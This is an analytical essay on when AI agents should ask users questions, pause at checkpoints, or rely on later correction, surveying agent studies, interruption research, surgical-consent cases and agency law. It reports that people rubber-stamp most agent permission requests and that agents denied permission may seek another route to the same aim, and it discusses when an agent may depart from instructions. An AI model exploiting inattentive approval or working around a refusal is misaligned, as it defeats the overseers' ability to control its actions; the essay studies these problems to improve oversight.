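People noticed far fewer than 86% of mistakes in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. In the aquarium task, ten of the twelve final answers were wrong. The most common reason was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. This happened to six participants, three of whom noticed.

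Twelve people, most of them from the first group, then judged finished answers using three experimental summaries of the agent's work. They recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The three summaries came with different tasks, so the ranking is uncertain, but all three figures are low. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable, as they will when a subscription agent follows the manager's order exactly.

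The researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new display and tested it on twelve other people. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. With the new one, they caught errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271, but those who missed an error were more confident in their judgment, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. If managers noticed wrong work at this 54% rate, acting first would yield 7.9 after a finding of poor support and 8.7 after a data error, and asking would be better in both cases.

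These participants were looking for factual errors, and a manager may find it easier to spot work they didn't want. A manager who wanted a better support desk is very unlikely to overlook a discount campaign. But a mistaken assumption about the user can be as hard to spot as a factual error. In the aquarium task, the agent often assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, so it didn't look for resident prices. Only two people noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

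Accepting flawed work is different from overlooking the flaw. One participant saw that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided that five was probably enough. That person had weighed the missing recipe against the trouble of getting it, as the manager should. The calculation should include a loss only where the user would have wanted the work redone.

### An agent that expects to be corrected

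Nguyen-Hien and colleagues developed REVOIR, a method that accounts for possible corrections and needs no extra training. Like the method of Dong and colleagues, it values a question by predicting the user's reply under each likely interpretation of the request, then subtracts the burden of asking. But when the user can object, it values acting differently, as the expected quality of an immediate answer, plus what a second attempt would add if the user corrected the first, minus the effort of writing the correction. The agent asks or acts, depending on which has the higher value.

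The method estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the probability of the most likely interpretation. In the subscription example, after a finding of poor support, that would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is also the chance that the agent's guess is wrong. The method in effect assumes that the user will notice every wrong guess. An agent that used this estimate would act, expecting 9.5, but would get 7.9 if managers noticed only 54% of wrong guesses.

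Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the method on ambiguous questions such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which has different answers for the 1947 film and the 1994 remake. A language model played the user. In one version of the test, the agent's first answer was final. In the other, the simulated user corrected the agent whenever an answer didn't match the intended meaning of the question.

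The most detailed results are for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with seven limits on how many words the user would read and write without penalty. The agent asked between 1.9 and 5.6 questions on average when its first answer was final. When the user could correct the answer, it asked between 1.0 and 2.7 and received about 1.3 corrections. Allowing corrections reduced the total number of questions and corrections at six of the seven limits, but increased it from 1.94 to 2.24 at the tightest. The total rose for every other method tested. For one that asked questions until it was sufficiently certain, it rose from 3.9 to 11.9. Answers scored slightly higher with corrections, at about 0.57 out of 1 instead of about 0.54.

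Real users might send fewer corrections than the simulated user did. Nine people read conversations and judged whether the agent's last answer would have satisfied them. They would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected, including six that conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. REVOIR held up well in a separate test where the simulated user was inattentive and gave less helpful replies, such as "Just go with your best guess". But that test did not make the user overlook wrong answers.

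The largest reported gain comes from ADAPT, a benchmark in which an agent prepares meals in a text simulation for people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for people whose preferences appeared among the examples in its prompt, 56% for new people, and about 50% when it had no examples. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. This is good evidence that REVOIR chooses questions well. But REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, and ADAPT did not allow corrections, so the result can't show whether an agent should rely on being corrected or how it should respond to something it finds midway.

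Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested whether more reasoning alone would lead a model to make these decisions well. They gave GPT-5.4-mini the ambiguous questions at five levels of reasoning effort, with an ordinary prompt that let it either ask or answer. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether to ask. These were small models with no instructions about the downsides of asking, so larger ones might behave differently. But developers can't assume that an agent will ask better questions just because it reasons for longer.

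With some reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite avoided the choice on the Santa question by listing the actors from several versions, and its one-shot answers scored higher than those of any method that consulted the user. The scoring did not penalize length or answers to questions the user hadn't meant. Even so, covering every interpretation is sensible when each one takes a single line. Building both a campaign and a better support desk would take the subscription agent a lot of work, but it can outline both on one page.

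### Can agents carry out a correction?

A correction helps only if the agent acts on it properly. If the subscription agent did so 80% of the time, acting first would yield 8.7 after a finding of poor support, even if the manager noticed everything. This assumes the agent would reliably do the right work if it asked first.

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle a change to the user's request partway through a task. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks on copies of websites, including a shop, a map and a forum. The user can add a missing detail, revise a wrong one or retract an unnecessary one. The change arrives after the agent has taken 60% as many actions as it needed in an earlier run on the original request. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows how many tasks each model completed after receiving the change.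 The figures in brackets are for runs in which the change never arrived.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
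| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

Agents that recovered usually did so quickly. After an addition, Opus had completed about 50% of tasks within ten actions and 55% within thirty. Between those points, Sonnet rose from about 40% to 44% and Haiku from 33% to 38%. An agent still struggling ten actions after a correction is therefore unlikely to succeed by carrying on, so it may be a good time to ask for help.

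In one failed run, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user gave a different starting point. Zou and colleagues say the agent may acknowledge such a message, but in this run it left the old starting point in the map's search form and reported times for the wrong route. A subscription agent could make the same mistake by rewriting the campaign's text for a new audience but sending it to the old mailing list.

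Many of these tasks were hard for 2025 models even without a mid-task change, so the low success rates do not mean that corrections failed half the time or more. The runs in brackets never received the missing information, so comparing the two figures shows that agents used the change, but not how much they lost by getting it late. Comparing early and late changes is more informative. Opus completed 47% of tasks when the change came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four-fifths of the way through, while Sonnet went from 47% to 42%. (The published figures for the other four models partly repeat one another, apparently by mistake.) Late changes therefore did not consistently lead to more failures, although these percentages ignore any work the agent had to throw away.

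The changes are also scripted. A language model removed or altered a detail in each original request, then wrote a message that restored it. The message arrives on schedule regardless of what the agent has found, so the user never has to notice that a correction is needed. InterruptBench therefore tests whether an agent can follow a correction, but not whether a manager who received a finished discount campaign would realize that it was the wrong response to poor support.

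### When correction can replace a pause

Correction works well for a draft. If the agent writes a campaign email in a tone the manager dislikes, the manager will notice at once and the agent can rewrite it in a minute. Asking about the tone beforehand would take longer than fixing it, and the manager might not have a clear answer until they had read a draft.

Correction afterwards works badly for irreversible steps, such as sending that email to ten thousand people. The manager may notice the mistake immediately, but an apology doesn't undo it.

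Some work is easy to redo, but the user can't tell from it why they might want it redone. Suppose the agent discovers that poor support drove customers away, decides that the manager probably wants the campaign anyway, and delivers a polished one. The manager may approve it without learning about the support problem, and so never have a chance to reconsider. Before relying on correction, the agent should put the finding at the top of what it delivers, along with the guess it made: "Most people left because of poor support. I assumed you still wanted the discount campaign." This gives the manager a chance to object, though the studies of displays suggest that not every manager will notice a stated assumption.

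An agent can also limit rework by delivering less at a time. If it writes one email and shows it to the manager before writing the other nine, a wrong guess wastes a tenth of the writing. However, the manager then has to review the work more often, which takes time even when nothing is wrong.

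## When to stop: at the start, on a finding or at fixed checkpoints

An agent that shows one email before writing the other nine has chosen when to stop as well as what to show. It could instead have asked about possible findings before it started, or paused as soon as it found a reason to in the analysis. The manager could have set a fixed checkpoint by adding "show me the results before you go on" to the original order.

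### Asking before the work starts

In the subscription example, the manager's reply is worth the interruption only if the cause turns out to be poor support or a data error. An agent that wants to settle everything at the start would therefore ask two hypothetical questions, "What should I do if the cause is poor support?" and "What if the data are wrong?"

Suppose managers correctly predict their own reaction 80% of the time. Following the prediction then yields 8.4 after either finding. If the cause is price, the agent does better by following its own guess, which yields 9.6. The average is 0.5 × 9.6 + 0.5 × 8.4 = 9.0, or 7.0 after subtracting 2 for the two questions.

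| What the agent does | Average utility |
|---|---|
| Asks both hypothetical questions at the start | 7.00 |
| Asks only about poor support at the start | 7.84 |
| Never asks | 8.12 |
| Pauses only on finding poor support or a data error | 9.30 |

The gap arises only partly because managers predict their own reactions poorly. Even if they predicted perfectly, asking both questions would yield 9.8 − 2 = 7.8, which is less than never asking. The bigger problem is that the agent asks both questions every time, while an agent that waits for the finding asks one question half the time, which subtracts 0.5 on average. Combining the two hypothetical questions in one message that subtracts 1 would help, but at 80% accuracy it would yield 8.0, still slightly less than 8.12.

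The agent has more reason to ask early when a later pause would do more harm. Perhaps the manager is about to board a long flight, and the advertising slot will be gone before they land. If a late pause subtracts more than 4, it is never worth making, and the agent is back to 8.12. A hypothetical question about support would then add 0.72, and one about the data error would add 0.16. Neither is worth asking if the question itself subtracts 1. But a manager who has just typed a request is still at the keyboard, so a question then might subtract only 0.2. In that case, the agent should ask about support but not about the data error. With these figures, asking about support at the start is better than pausing on that finding once the later pause subtracts more than about 2.3.

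One question about the manager's purpose might also replace several hypothetical ones. The manager can answer "What do you want the campaign to achieve?" without foreseeing any findings. If the answer let the agent choose the right work 90% of the time after a finding of poor support or a data error, asking would yield 9.4 − 1 = 8.4, which is better than never asking but worse than pausing on the finding.

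Designers of agent permission systems have had the same difficulty deciding in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposed systems and five commercial agents, which found that permissions set in advance may not fit later situations.

### How quickly an answer loses its value

Some of a user's wishes don't depend on what the analysis finds. A manager who refuses on principle to give discounts above 20% will refuse whatever the results are, so waiting to ask only risks wasted work.

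How fast does such an answer lose its value? Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, start from an upper bound:

*VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))*

Here VOI(t) is the value of receiving a missing piece of information at time *t*. C(t) is the agent's commitment, which ranges from 0, when none of its work so far depends on that information, to 1, when all of it does. If learning the discount limit was worth 4 at the start and C has reached 0.5, learning it now is worth at most 2.

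The bound relies on committed actions being irreversible, which is true of sent emails but not of drafts. Gulati and colleagues also define C awkwardly, as a share of the actions taken so far. If an agent's first action depends on the missing information, C is already 1 and the information is supposedly worthless. C makes more sense as a share of the work in the whole task.

They expected C to rise quickly for goals, because the goal affects almost every step. They expected it to rise more slowly for inputs, such as a file's location, because these affect fewer steps and the agent can sometimes find them by itself.

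To test this, they used 84 tasks that each lacked at least one detail. An automatic message supplied the missing detail after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the agent had needed with full instructions. The tasks came from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (short tasks with software tools), TheAgentCompany (simulated office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real code). Three models from 2025 attempted all the tasks, and a fourth attempted only those from MCP-Atlas. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

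| Missing detail and benchmark | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Goal, TheAgentCompany | 20% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 12% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Input, TheAgentCompany | 29% | 23% | 21% | 25% | 21% | 21% | 19% |
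| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

The first row fits the prediction well. In one of these tasks, the user wanted data exported for a spreadsheet but hadn't said that the file should be a CSV. Agents that learned this early produced the right file. When this detail arrived halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and by 90% all three had finished in the wrong format. By contrast, an agent that didn't know which table held the customer records could search the database until it found them.

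However, the steep drop in the first row is from 14 successes to 9 among only 18 task-model pairs. The pairs are also not independent, because several models attempted the same tasks. The published sample sizes for the other two benchmarks are too large to be right. SWE-Bench Pro contributed 18 tasks and three models, which makes 54 pairs, but the sample sizes for its four kinds of missing detail add up to 88.

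The abstract contains a much stronger claim, that supplying any kind of detail after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never supplying it. The SWE-Bench Pro results contradict this. Agents that learned the goal at 90% succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never learned it, and late answers about inputs also helped, possibly because code is easy to rewrite. On MCP-Atlas, late answers about goals made almost no difference. The one clear shortfall there was for inputs supplied at 90%, and it amounts to about two cases in 28. The TheAgentCompany results provide little evidence either way, because the tasks were so hard that agents usually failed even with full instructions.

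Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions in which agents could ask questions. The prompt warned that critical information might be missing and told the agents to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of its 100 sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The late questions and Gemini's failure to ask are more surprising given the prompt's instruction. The researchers call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, but every task was missing information, so asking in about half the sessions is not obviously too much. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 3% of sessions and Claude in 11%, so the results can't show whether the questions helped.

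### Goals that do not exist until a result appears

Asking about goals early makes sense when the user already has them. The user who left out the file format already wanted CSV, so the experimenters had a correct answer they could insert at any time. Nobody could have inserted the manager's wish for a student plan at the 10% mark, because the manager formed it only after seeing how many students had canceled. For such a wish, the bound gives a nonsensical result. Asking about it at the start has no value, so VOI(0) is zero, and the bound then implies that asking later has no value either.

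The reasoning about commitment still holds if the agent starts counting from the right point. The agent has to run the analysis whatever the manager wants done next, so running it doesn't commit the agent to either option. C stays at zero until the agent starts writing the campaign. The best time to ask is therefore after the finding and before any work that depends on the answer, which is near the start of the task for the file format and in the middle for the subscription agent.

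Choices often appear late in real tasks too. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that operates websites for blind and low-vision people, who may have no way of noticing the options an agent passes over. In their main example, a user asks for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water. Several flavors cost the same, and an ordinary agent picks one without mentioning the rest. The researchers interviewed four people about similar tasks they had done with such an agent. In 95% of the cases with several valid options, the participants hadn't realized there was a choice.

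Before each step, Morae's language model generates questions for itself about whether several options fit the request or the request leaves something out. If it finds an ambiguity, it checks whether it has enough information for the user to make an informed choice. If so, it pauses and lists the options. Otherwise, it gathers more information first. In the sparkling water example, it has to sort the products by price before it can find a tie to ask about.

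Peng and colleagues tested several methods on 256 tasks, half of which required a pause at a particular step. On average, pauses came at step 3.8 of 5.4. A version that wrote its list of questions at the start and kept to it made 41% of the necessary pauses. Writing new questions at every step raised this to 58%, and the full method, which also plans what to do before pausing, reached 70%. OpenAI's commercial agent, Operator, made 59%.

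Morae also paused too often. About 40% of its pauses were at the wrong step or in tasks that needed none. On tasks that needed no pause, it succeeded 45% of the time and Operator 56%. Its overall lead, 55% to 53%, depends on the even split between tasks that needed a pause and tasks that didn't. In the researchers' earlier field study, only about 32% of feasible requests left the user with a choice. With that mix, Operator would lead by roughly 54% to 51%.

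A success rate treats a needless pause and a missed one as equally bad, but users may not. Ten blind or low-vision people tried Morae, Operator and a simpler agent, and all ten preferred Morae. Their tasks took an average of 129 seconds with Morae and 87 with Operator, but they made an average of 4.0 choices that matched their preferences with Morae, compared with 3.0 with Operator. Pausing may not be the only reason they preferred Morae, since it also gave sound cues and worked better with their screen readers.

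### Checkpoints fixed in advance

Pausing on a finding, unlike pausing at a fixed checkpoint, requires the agent to recognize that the finding matters. In the subscription example, always stopping after the analysis yields 9.00. Stopping only for poor support or a data error yields 9.30 if the agent never overlooks either. If it recognizes only a share *r* of the findings that call for a pause and otherwise presses ahead on its best guess, its average is 8.12 + 1.18*r*, which exceeds 9.00 only if *r* is above about 75%. An agent that caught 70%, as Morae did, would do slightly better with the fixed checkpoint, even if it never paused needlessly. More capable agents may well exceed 75%, but a developer should measure this before removing the checkpoint.

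The manager knew enough to put this checkpoint after the analysis. In a task with thirty similar steps, the right place is less obvious. Zhou and colleagues developed a method for choosing it, based on how eight people dealt with agents' mistakes. These people usually checked whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, went through the steps from the beginning to diagnose the problem. They then corrected the faulty step and waited while the agent redid everything after it. In 40 trials, they went on to diagnosis 35 times and to correction 33 times.

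Frequent checks use up time on confirming, and rare checks make diagnosing and redoing slower. Let *i* be the last step the user has verified and *j* the step after which they will check next. The expected time from there to the end of the task is:

*T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at step m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + V(m − 1)]*

The sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. Diagnosing means inspecting steps *i* + 1 to *m*, and redoing means repeating steps *m* to *j*. V(k) is the lowest expected time from step *k* to the end, given the best choice of later checks. A program can compute V by starting from the last step, where there is always a check, and working backwards.

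Suppose a task has two steps. Confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5, and redoing a step takes 60. The table leaves out the time spent explaining corrections. That time doesn't affect the schedule, because the user has to explain each error no matter when they find it.

| Chance that each step is right | Check after both steps | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58 seconds | 64 seconds |
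| 90% | 37 seconds | 34 seconds |
| 99% | 22 seconds | 12 seconds |

The middle check saves time only if the agent is fairly unreliable. Zhou and colleagues assumed per-step success rates between 87.5% and 93%, based on agents that completed only about a third of their tasks without error. For a more reliable agent, the same method would schedule fewer checks.

In a test of the schedules, 48 people supervised simulated agents that were shopping, editing images or playing a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the scheduled checks, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end. The scheduled checks cut the time by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early and by about 2% when the mistake came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Of the participants, 81% preferred the scheduled checks and 15% preferred to check at the end.

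The experimenters planted an error in the tasks they compared. Under the method's assumptions, about a third of such tasks would normally contain no errors, and extra checks can only slow those down. The average saving in ordinary use would therefore be less than 13.54%, even with agents as unreliable as these.

### Checks for errors and checks of goals

The schedule that works best for catching mistakes may work poorly for learning what the user wants. Zhou and colleagues' method requires an estimate of how reliable each step is, which a developer can make before the task begins. But whether the manager's goal needs checking depends on the results of the analysis.

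The method also assumes that users can clearly tell right results from wrong ones. In the early study, one agent booked a hotel that was slightly more expensive than necessary but had better transport links, and people had trouble deciding whether this was an error. That ambiguity makes it hard to judge the agent's accuracy, but an agent checking the user's goals should raise the choice, since only the traveler can decide how much a shorter journey is worth.

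For the same reason, an answer to one kind of check doesn't settle the other. A manager who looks over the analysis and replies "looks right" has confirmed the figures, not the campaign. The agent should ask a separate question about the campaign, but can include it in the same message. If the manager is already checking the analysis for errors, one more question might subtract 0.2 instead of 1. Asking would then be worthwhile even if the cause was price, where a reliable reply is worth 0.4.

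### What an interruption costs

The deduction of 1 for a question has to cover more than the time it takes to answer. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people to play a personnel manager and answer sets of 12 emails. In two of the three sets, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them with a question about every two minutes. Excluding the time spent on these questions, people finished a set in 22.8 minutes without interruptions and in about 20.5 minutes with them. When interrupted, they made no more errors and were just as polite, but they wrote slightly shorter emails.

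The interrupted participants worked faster, but they also reported more stress, frustration, effort and time pressure. On a 20-point scale, average stress rose from 6.9 to more than 9, and frustration rose from 4.7 to about 6.5. Their speed was the same whether the supervisor asked about personnel matters or about hot dogs for the company party. A developer who measured only how quickly users finished their other work might therefore conclude that an agent's questions did no harm. However, the supervisor asked a question every two minutes, far more often than the subscription agent would, and we can't tell from these results how much stress a single question adds.

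Timing matters for the user as well as for the task. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) used models of people's tasks to predict when their mental load would be high or low, then interrupted them at different moments. The timing affected people's emotional state and how favorably they judged the source of the interruption. According to *A Method, System, and Tools for Intelligent Interruption Management* (Adamczyk, Iqbal and Bailey, 2005), waiting for a better moment in someone's work reduces the harm from interrupting them. A question that is ready at 10:05 may therefore be better asked at 10:20, when the manager has finished a report, if the wait doesn't hold up the campaign.

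People also differ in how much they mind being asked. One participant in the Morae study was happy for the agent to carry on alone but thought others might want more pauses. In the subscription example, these differences change which questions are worth asking. If a manager always answers correctly and a question subtracts only 0.3, the agent should ask even when the cause is price, but if a question subtracts 3, it should ask only about support.

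*PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can infer users' working preferences from their behavior. Some of the simulated users want to confirm every action, some want to approve related actions as a group, and some want no confirmations. Others differ over whether the agent should clear up every ambiguity at once or raise each one as it comes up. The users never state these preferences directly. Four models did the tasks with and without a sample of earlier conversation from which they could infer the preferences. With the sample, their average score for matching the user's preference rose from 3.3 to 3.9 out of 5, and they completed the tasks slightly more accurately.

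The conversation sample may not account for all of the improvement. Both prompts included an instruction to avoid unnecessary interruptions, but only the one with the sample included a warning of a penalty for excessive messages to the user. The four models also did the scoring, although their scores agreed moderately to strongly with those of five human volunteers on a small sample. Since Li and colleagues assigned the tastes themselves, the test can't show how common each taste is among real people.

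A general preference for not being interrupted is also different from a judgment that silence is best for a particular task. Zhou and colleagues' participants expected to need few checks on a shopping task because it looked easy, then became frustrated when the agent made mistakes. Someone who usually dislikes questions may still want to be asked about a data error that makes the whole campaign pointless.

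### When approval becomes automatic

So far, each question has subtracted a fixed amount, whatever came before it. But if an agent asks often enough, people may stop reading the questions, which would make every later reply less useful.

The best evidence comes from programming agents, which ask permission to run commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous one. The testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous requests. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

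Anthropic published these figures to explain why an automatic reviewer would replace most of the requests, so it had an interest in showing that people are bad at this. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even so, 17% is a poor result for people who had seen few requests.

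Reviews of agents' finished code show a similar trend, but the cause is less clear. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of changes written by humans fell over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

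Yu and colleagues argue that habit explains this better than growing, justified trust does, because the reviewers who began to approve more also commented less. But reviewers have little to comment on when they find nothing wrong, so better code from the agents would produce the same pattern. The researchers did not measure code quality over time and accept that they cannot rule this out.

Programmers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) report clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about agents and people's files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions had gone through on automatic approval. Some users had chosen this setting because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31 of the reports, including some of those 80, a request showed a command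 without explaining what it would do to the files. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), the only alternative commercial agents offer is often an automatic reviewer that users have little or no control over.

People approve some requests less readily than others. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent shows them, compared with 3% of requests to run a command. Plans may be wrong more often, but a plan also gives the user something to have an opinion about. A question about an intermediate result does too. For example, a user is unlikely to mistake "Most people left because of poor support. Do you still want the discount campaign?" for a routine request.

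Asking for permission is a poor substitute for that question. A manager who no longer wants the campaign might refuse to let the subscription agent send the discount codes. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies them permission, so the agent might then post the codes on the company's website. This feels like overreach if the user objected to the whole aim.

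An agent can also prepare for a manager who won't read its question. Suppose it finds a data error and asks the manager to approve a next step. With probability *q*, the manager reads the message and makes the right choice. Otherwise, the manager approves whatever the agent proposes. If the agent proposes the original campaign, an unread approval yields only 4.4 on average, and pausing beats pressing ahead only if *q* is above 75%. If the agent proposes the other work, which is its best guess after a data error, an unread approval yields 7.6, and pausing is worthwhile if *q* is above about 42%. The agent should therefore propose what it would have done without asking, even if that departs from the original order.

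## When the user cannot be reached or has said not to stop

Proposing a sensible default helps when a manager skims the agent's question, but it helps less when the manager is asleep or told the agent at the start not to ask questions. Surgeons have long faced a harder version of this problem, because a patient under anesthetic can't answer until the operation is over.

### A surprise at 11 p.m.

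Suppose the manager sets the subscription agent to work and goes home. At 11 p.m. the agent finds something it should ask about, but nobody will read a message before 8 a.m. Assume that an idle night subtracts 2 from the value of the result, because everything starts later, and that half of the night's work, such as cleaning the customer list, is useful whatever the manager decides. As before, a question subtracts 1 and the manager answers correctly.

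| What the agent does overnight | After finding poor support | After finding a data error |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes its best guess without asking | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Leaves a question and stops | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Leaves a question and does only the shared work | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Leaves a question, does the shared work, then drafts its best guess | 8.5 | 8.7 |

After a data error, stopping for the night is worse than guessing. But leaving a question and carrying on with useful work beats both.

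The last row assumes that the manager judges the draft on its merits. But a nearly finished campaign is tempting to approve at 8 a.m., even for a manager who would have chosen the other work the night before. If the agent finds poor support, it should stop after the shared work if more than about one in seven of the managers who wanted the other work would accept the campaign anyway.

Shared work is limited because the agent can only serve the goals it has thought of. If it tidies the customer list by deleting dates of birth, it has ruled out a student plan that neither it nor the manager had considered. Leaving questions overnight can also cause problems. The agent has to keep checking for a reply, and a manager who wakes up to fifteen questions may approve them all without reading them, as people do with permission requests.

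Some steps should wait until morning in any case. The agent can write the emails overnight without sending them, which preserves the quasi-option value of being able to learn before acting. But it needs to choose a clean place to stop. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith compare the model to a surgeon, who should decline a worrying operation beforehand rather than abandon it partway through. Leaving a mailing half sent or a database in two formats may be worse than finishing or never starting. The agent should therefore look for objections before it begins such a step.

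The agent can also hand over a partial result, such as the analysis with the finding at the top but without the campaign. That suits a manager who has time to decide. If the manager needs something to present to the board at 9 a.m., the agent should have its best guess ready and mark it as a guess.

### While the patient is under anesthetic

A surgeon who wants to ask the patient about an unexpected finding has to close the incision, wait for the patient to wake up and perhaps operate again. Courts in the United States and Canada have ruled on when a surgeon may go ahead without asking.

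| Case | What the patient agreed to | What the surgeon found and did | The court sided with |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mohr v. Williams* (Minnesota, 1905) | Surgery on the right ear | Found the left ear in worse condition and operated on that one | The patient |
| *Marshall v. Curry* (Nova Scotia, 1933) | A hernia repair | Found a diseased testicle, judged it a danger to the patient and removed it | The surgeon |
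| *Murray v. McMurchy* (British Columbia, 1949) | A cesarean section | Found fibroid tumors that could make another pregnancy dangerous and tied the patient's tubes | The patient |
| *Kennedy v. Parrott* (North Carolina, 1956) | Removal of the appendix | Found ovarian cysts and punctured them | The surgeon |

The two Canadian cases differ in whether waiting would have endangered the patient. The judge in *Marshall* accepted that the surgeon had acted to protect the patient's life and health, and that postponing the removal would have been unreasonable. In *Murray*, sterilizing the patient during the cesarean was convenient, but waiting to ask her would not have harmed her.

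It isn't enough that most patients would have agreed. Suppose a second operation would subtract 5 from the patient's utility and an unwanted sterilization would subtract 100. Going ahead is then right only if the chance that she would object is below 5%. A surgeon would need to know her very well to be that sure, since whether to risk another pregnancy depends on how much she wants a child, which no examination can reveal. Medical ethics distinguishes what would be good for the patient from what she would choose. Presumed consent is about what she would choose, though doctors sometimes treat it as a judgment about what would be good for her.

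The court in *Mohr* did not dispute the surgeon's skill, and it accepted that a surgeon may treat an unforeseen condition that threatens the patient's life or health, but it found no such emergency in the left ear. The court in *Kennedy* gave surgeons more latitude, reasoning that in major internal surgery neither patient nor surgeon can know in advance what the surgeon will find, so consent is normally general. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, that consent lets the surgeon treat other diseased tissue in the area of the incision when sound judgment calls for it and nobody is available to consent for the patient.

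A surgeon can avoid much of this by asking beforehand, "If I find a cyst, do you want me to treat it?" In the subscription example, such hypothetical questions usually weren't worth asking because the agent could ask later, which a surgeon can't easily do.

An agent has less excuse than a surgeon for going ahead, because its user will wake up in a few hours and the work can usually wait. But the law protects a person's body more strictly than a marketing budget, so an agent that fixes a second broken link while repairing the first doesn't need the kind of justification that *Mohr* required.

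### When circumstances overtake the instructions

The law of agency covers people who act for someone else (the principal). It doesn't treat a program as an agent, so it is only a guide for software, but it has long dealt with what happens when circumstances change after an instruction is given. The standard American summary is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). Section 8.09 requires an agent to follow the principal's lawful instructions. Under section 3.09, however, the agent's authority ends, even without a message from the principal, once the agent should reasonably conclude from the circumstances that the principal "no longer would assent" to the action. Section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook, an online collection of legal teaching materials, ties authority to the agent's reasonable understanding of the principal's objectives at the time the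 agent decides how to act.

Suppose a human employee were doing the subscription task. After a data error, there is a 70% chance that the manager doesn't want the campaign, so the employee has arguably lost the authority to build it. After a finding of poor support, the chance is 50%, and the employee can't reasonably conclude that the manager would object. But a reply is most useful after this second finding, because the employee can't tell whether the original plan is still right. Section 3.09 covers cases where the plan is probably wrong, so an agent that stopped only when its authority had lapsed would not pause after the finding of poor support.

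Losing the authority to build the campaign also doesn't give the employee the authority to do something else. Some states have a separate rule for that. The California Civil Code's *Power to disobey instructions*, in force since 1872, lets an agent depart from instructions when this is clearly in the principal's interest and there is no time to communicate. The Montana Code Annotated's *When agent may disobey instructions* (2013) has almost the same wording. Saylor Academy's textbook chapter *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency* describes a similar power in emergencies, when an agent who cannot practicably reach the principal may do what is reasonably necessary to prevent a substantial loss.

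It is not an emergency just because the manager is asleep. Suppose the agent discovers at 3 a.m. that a mailing scheduled for 6 a.m. will send discount codes to the wrong ten thousand people. A human employee in the agent's position, with access to the schedule, could justify postponing the mailing, but would have no comparable reason to spend the night redesigning the support desk.

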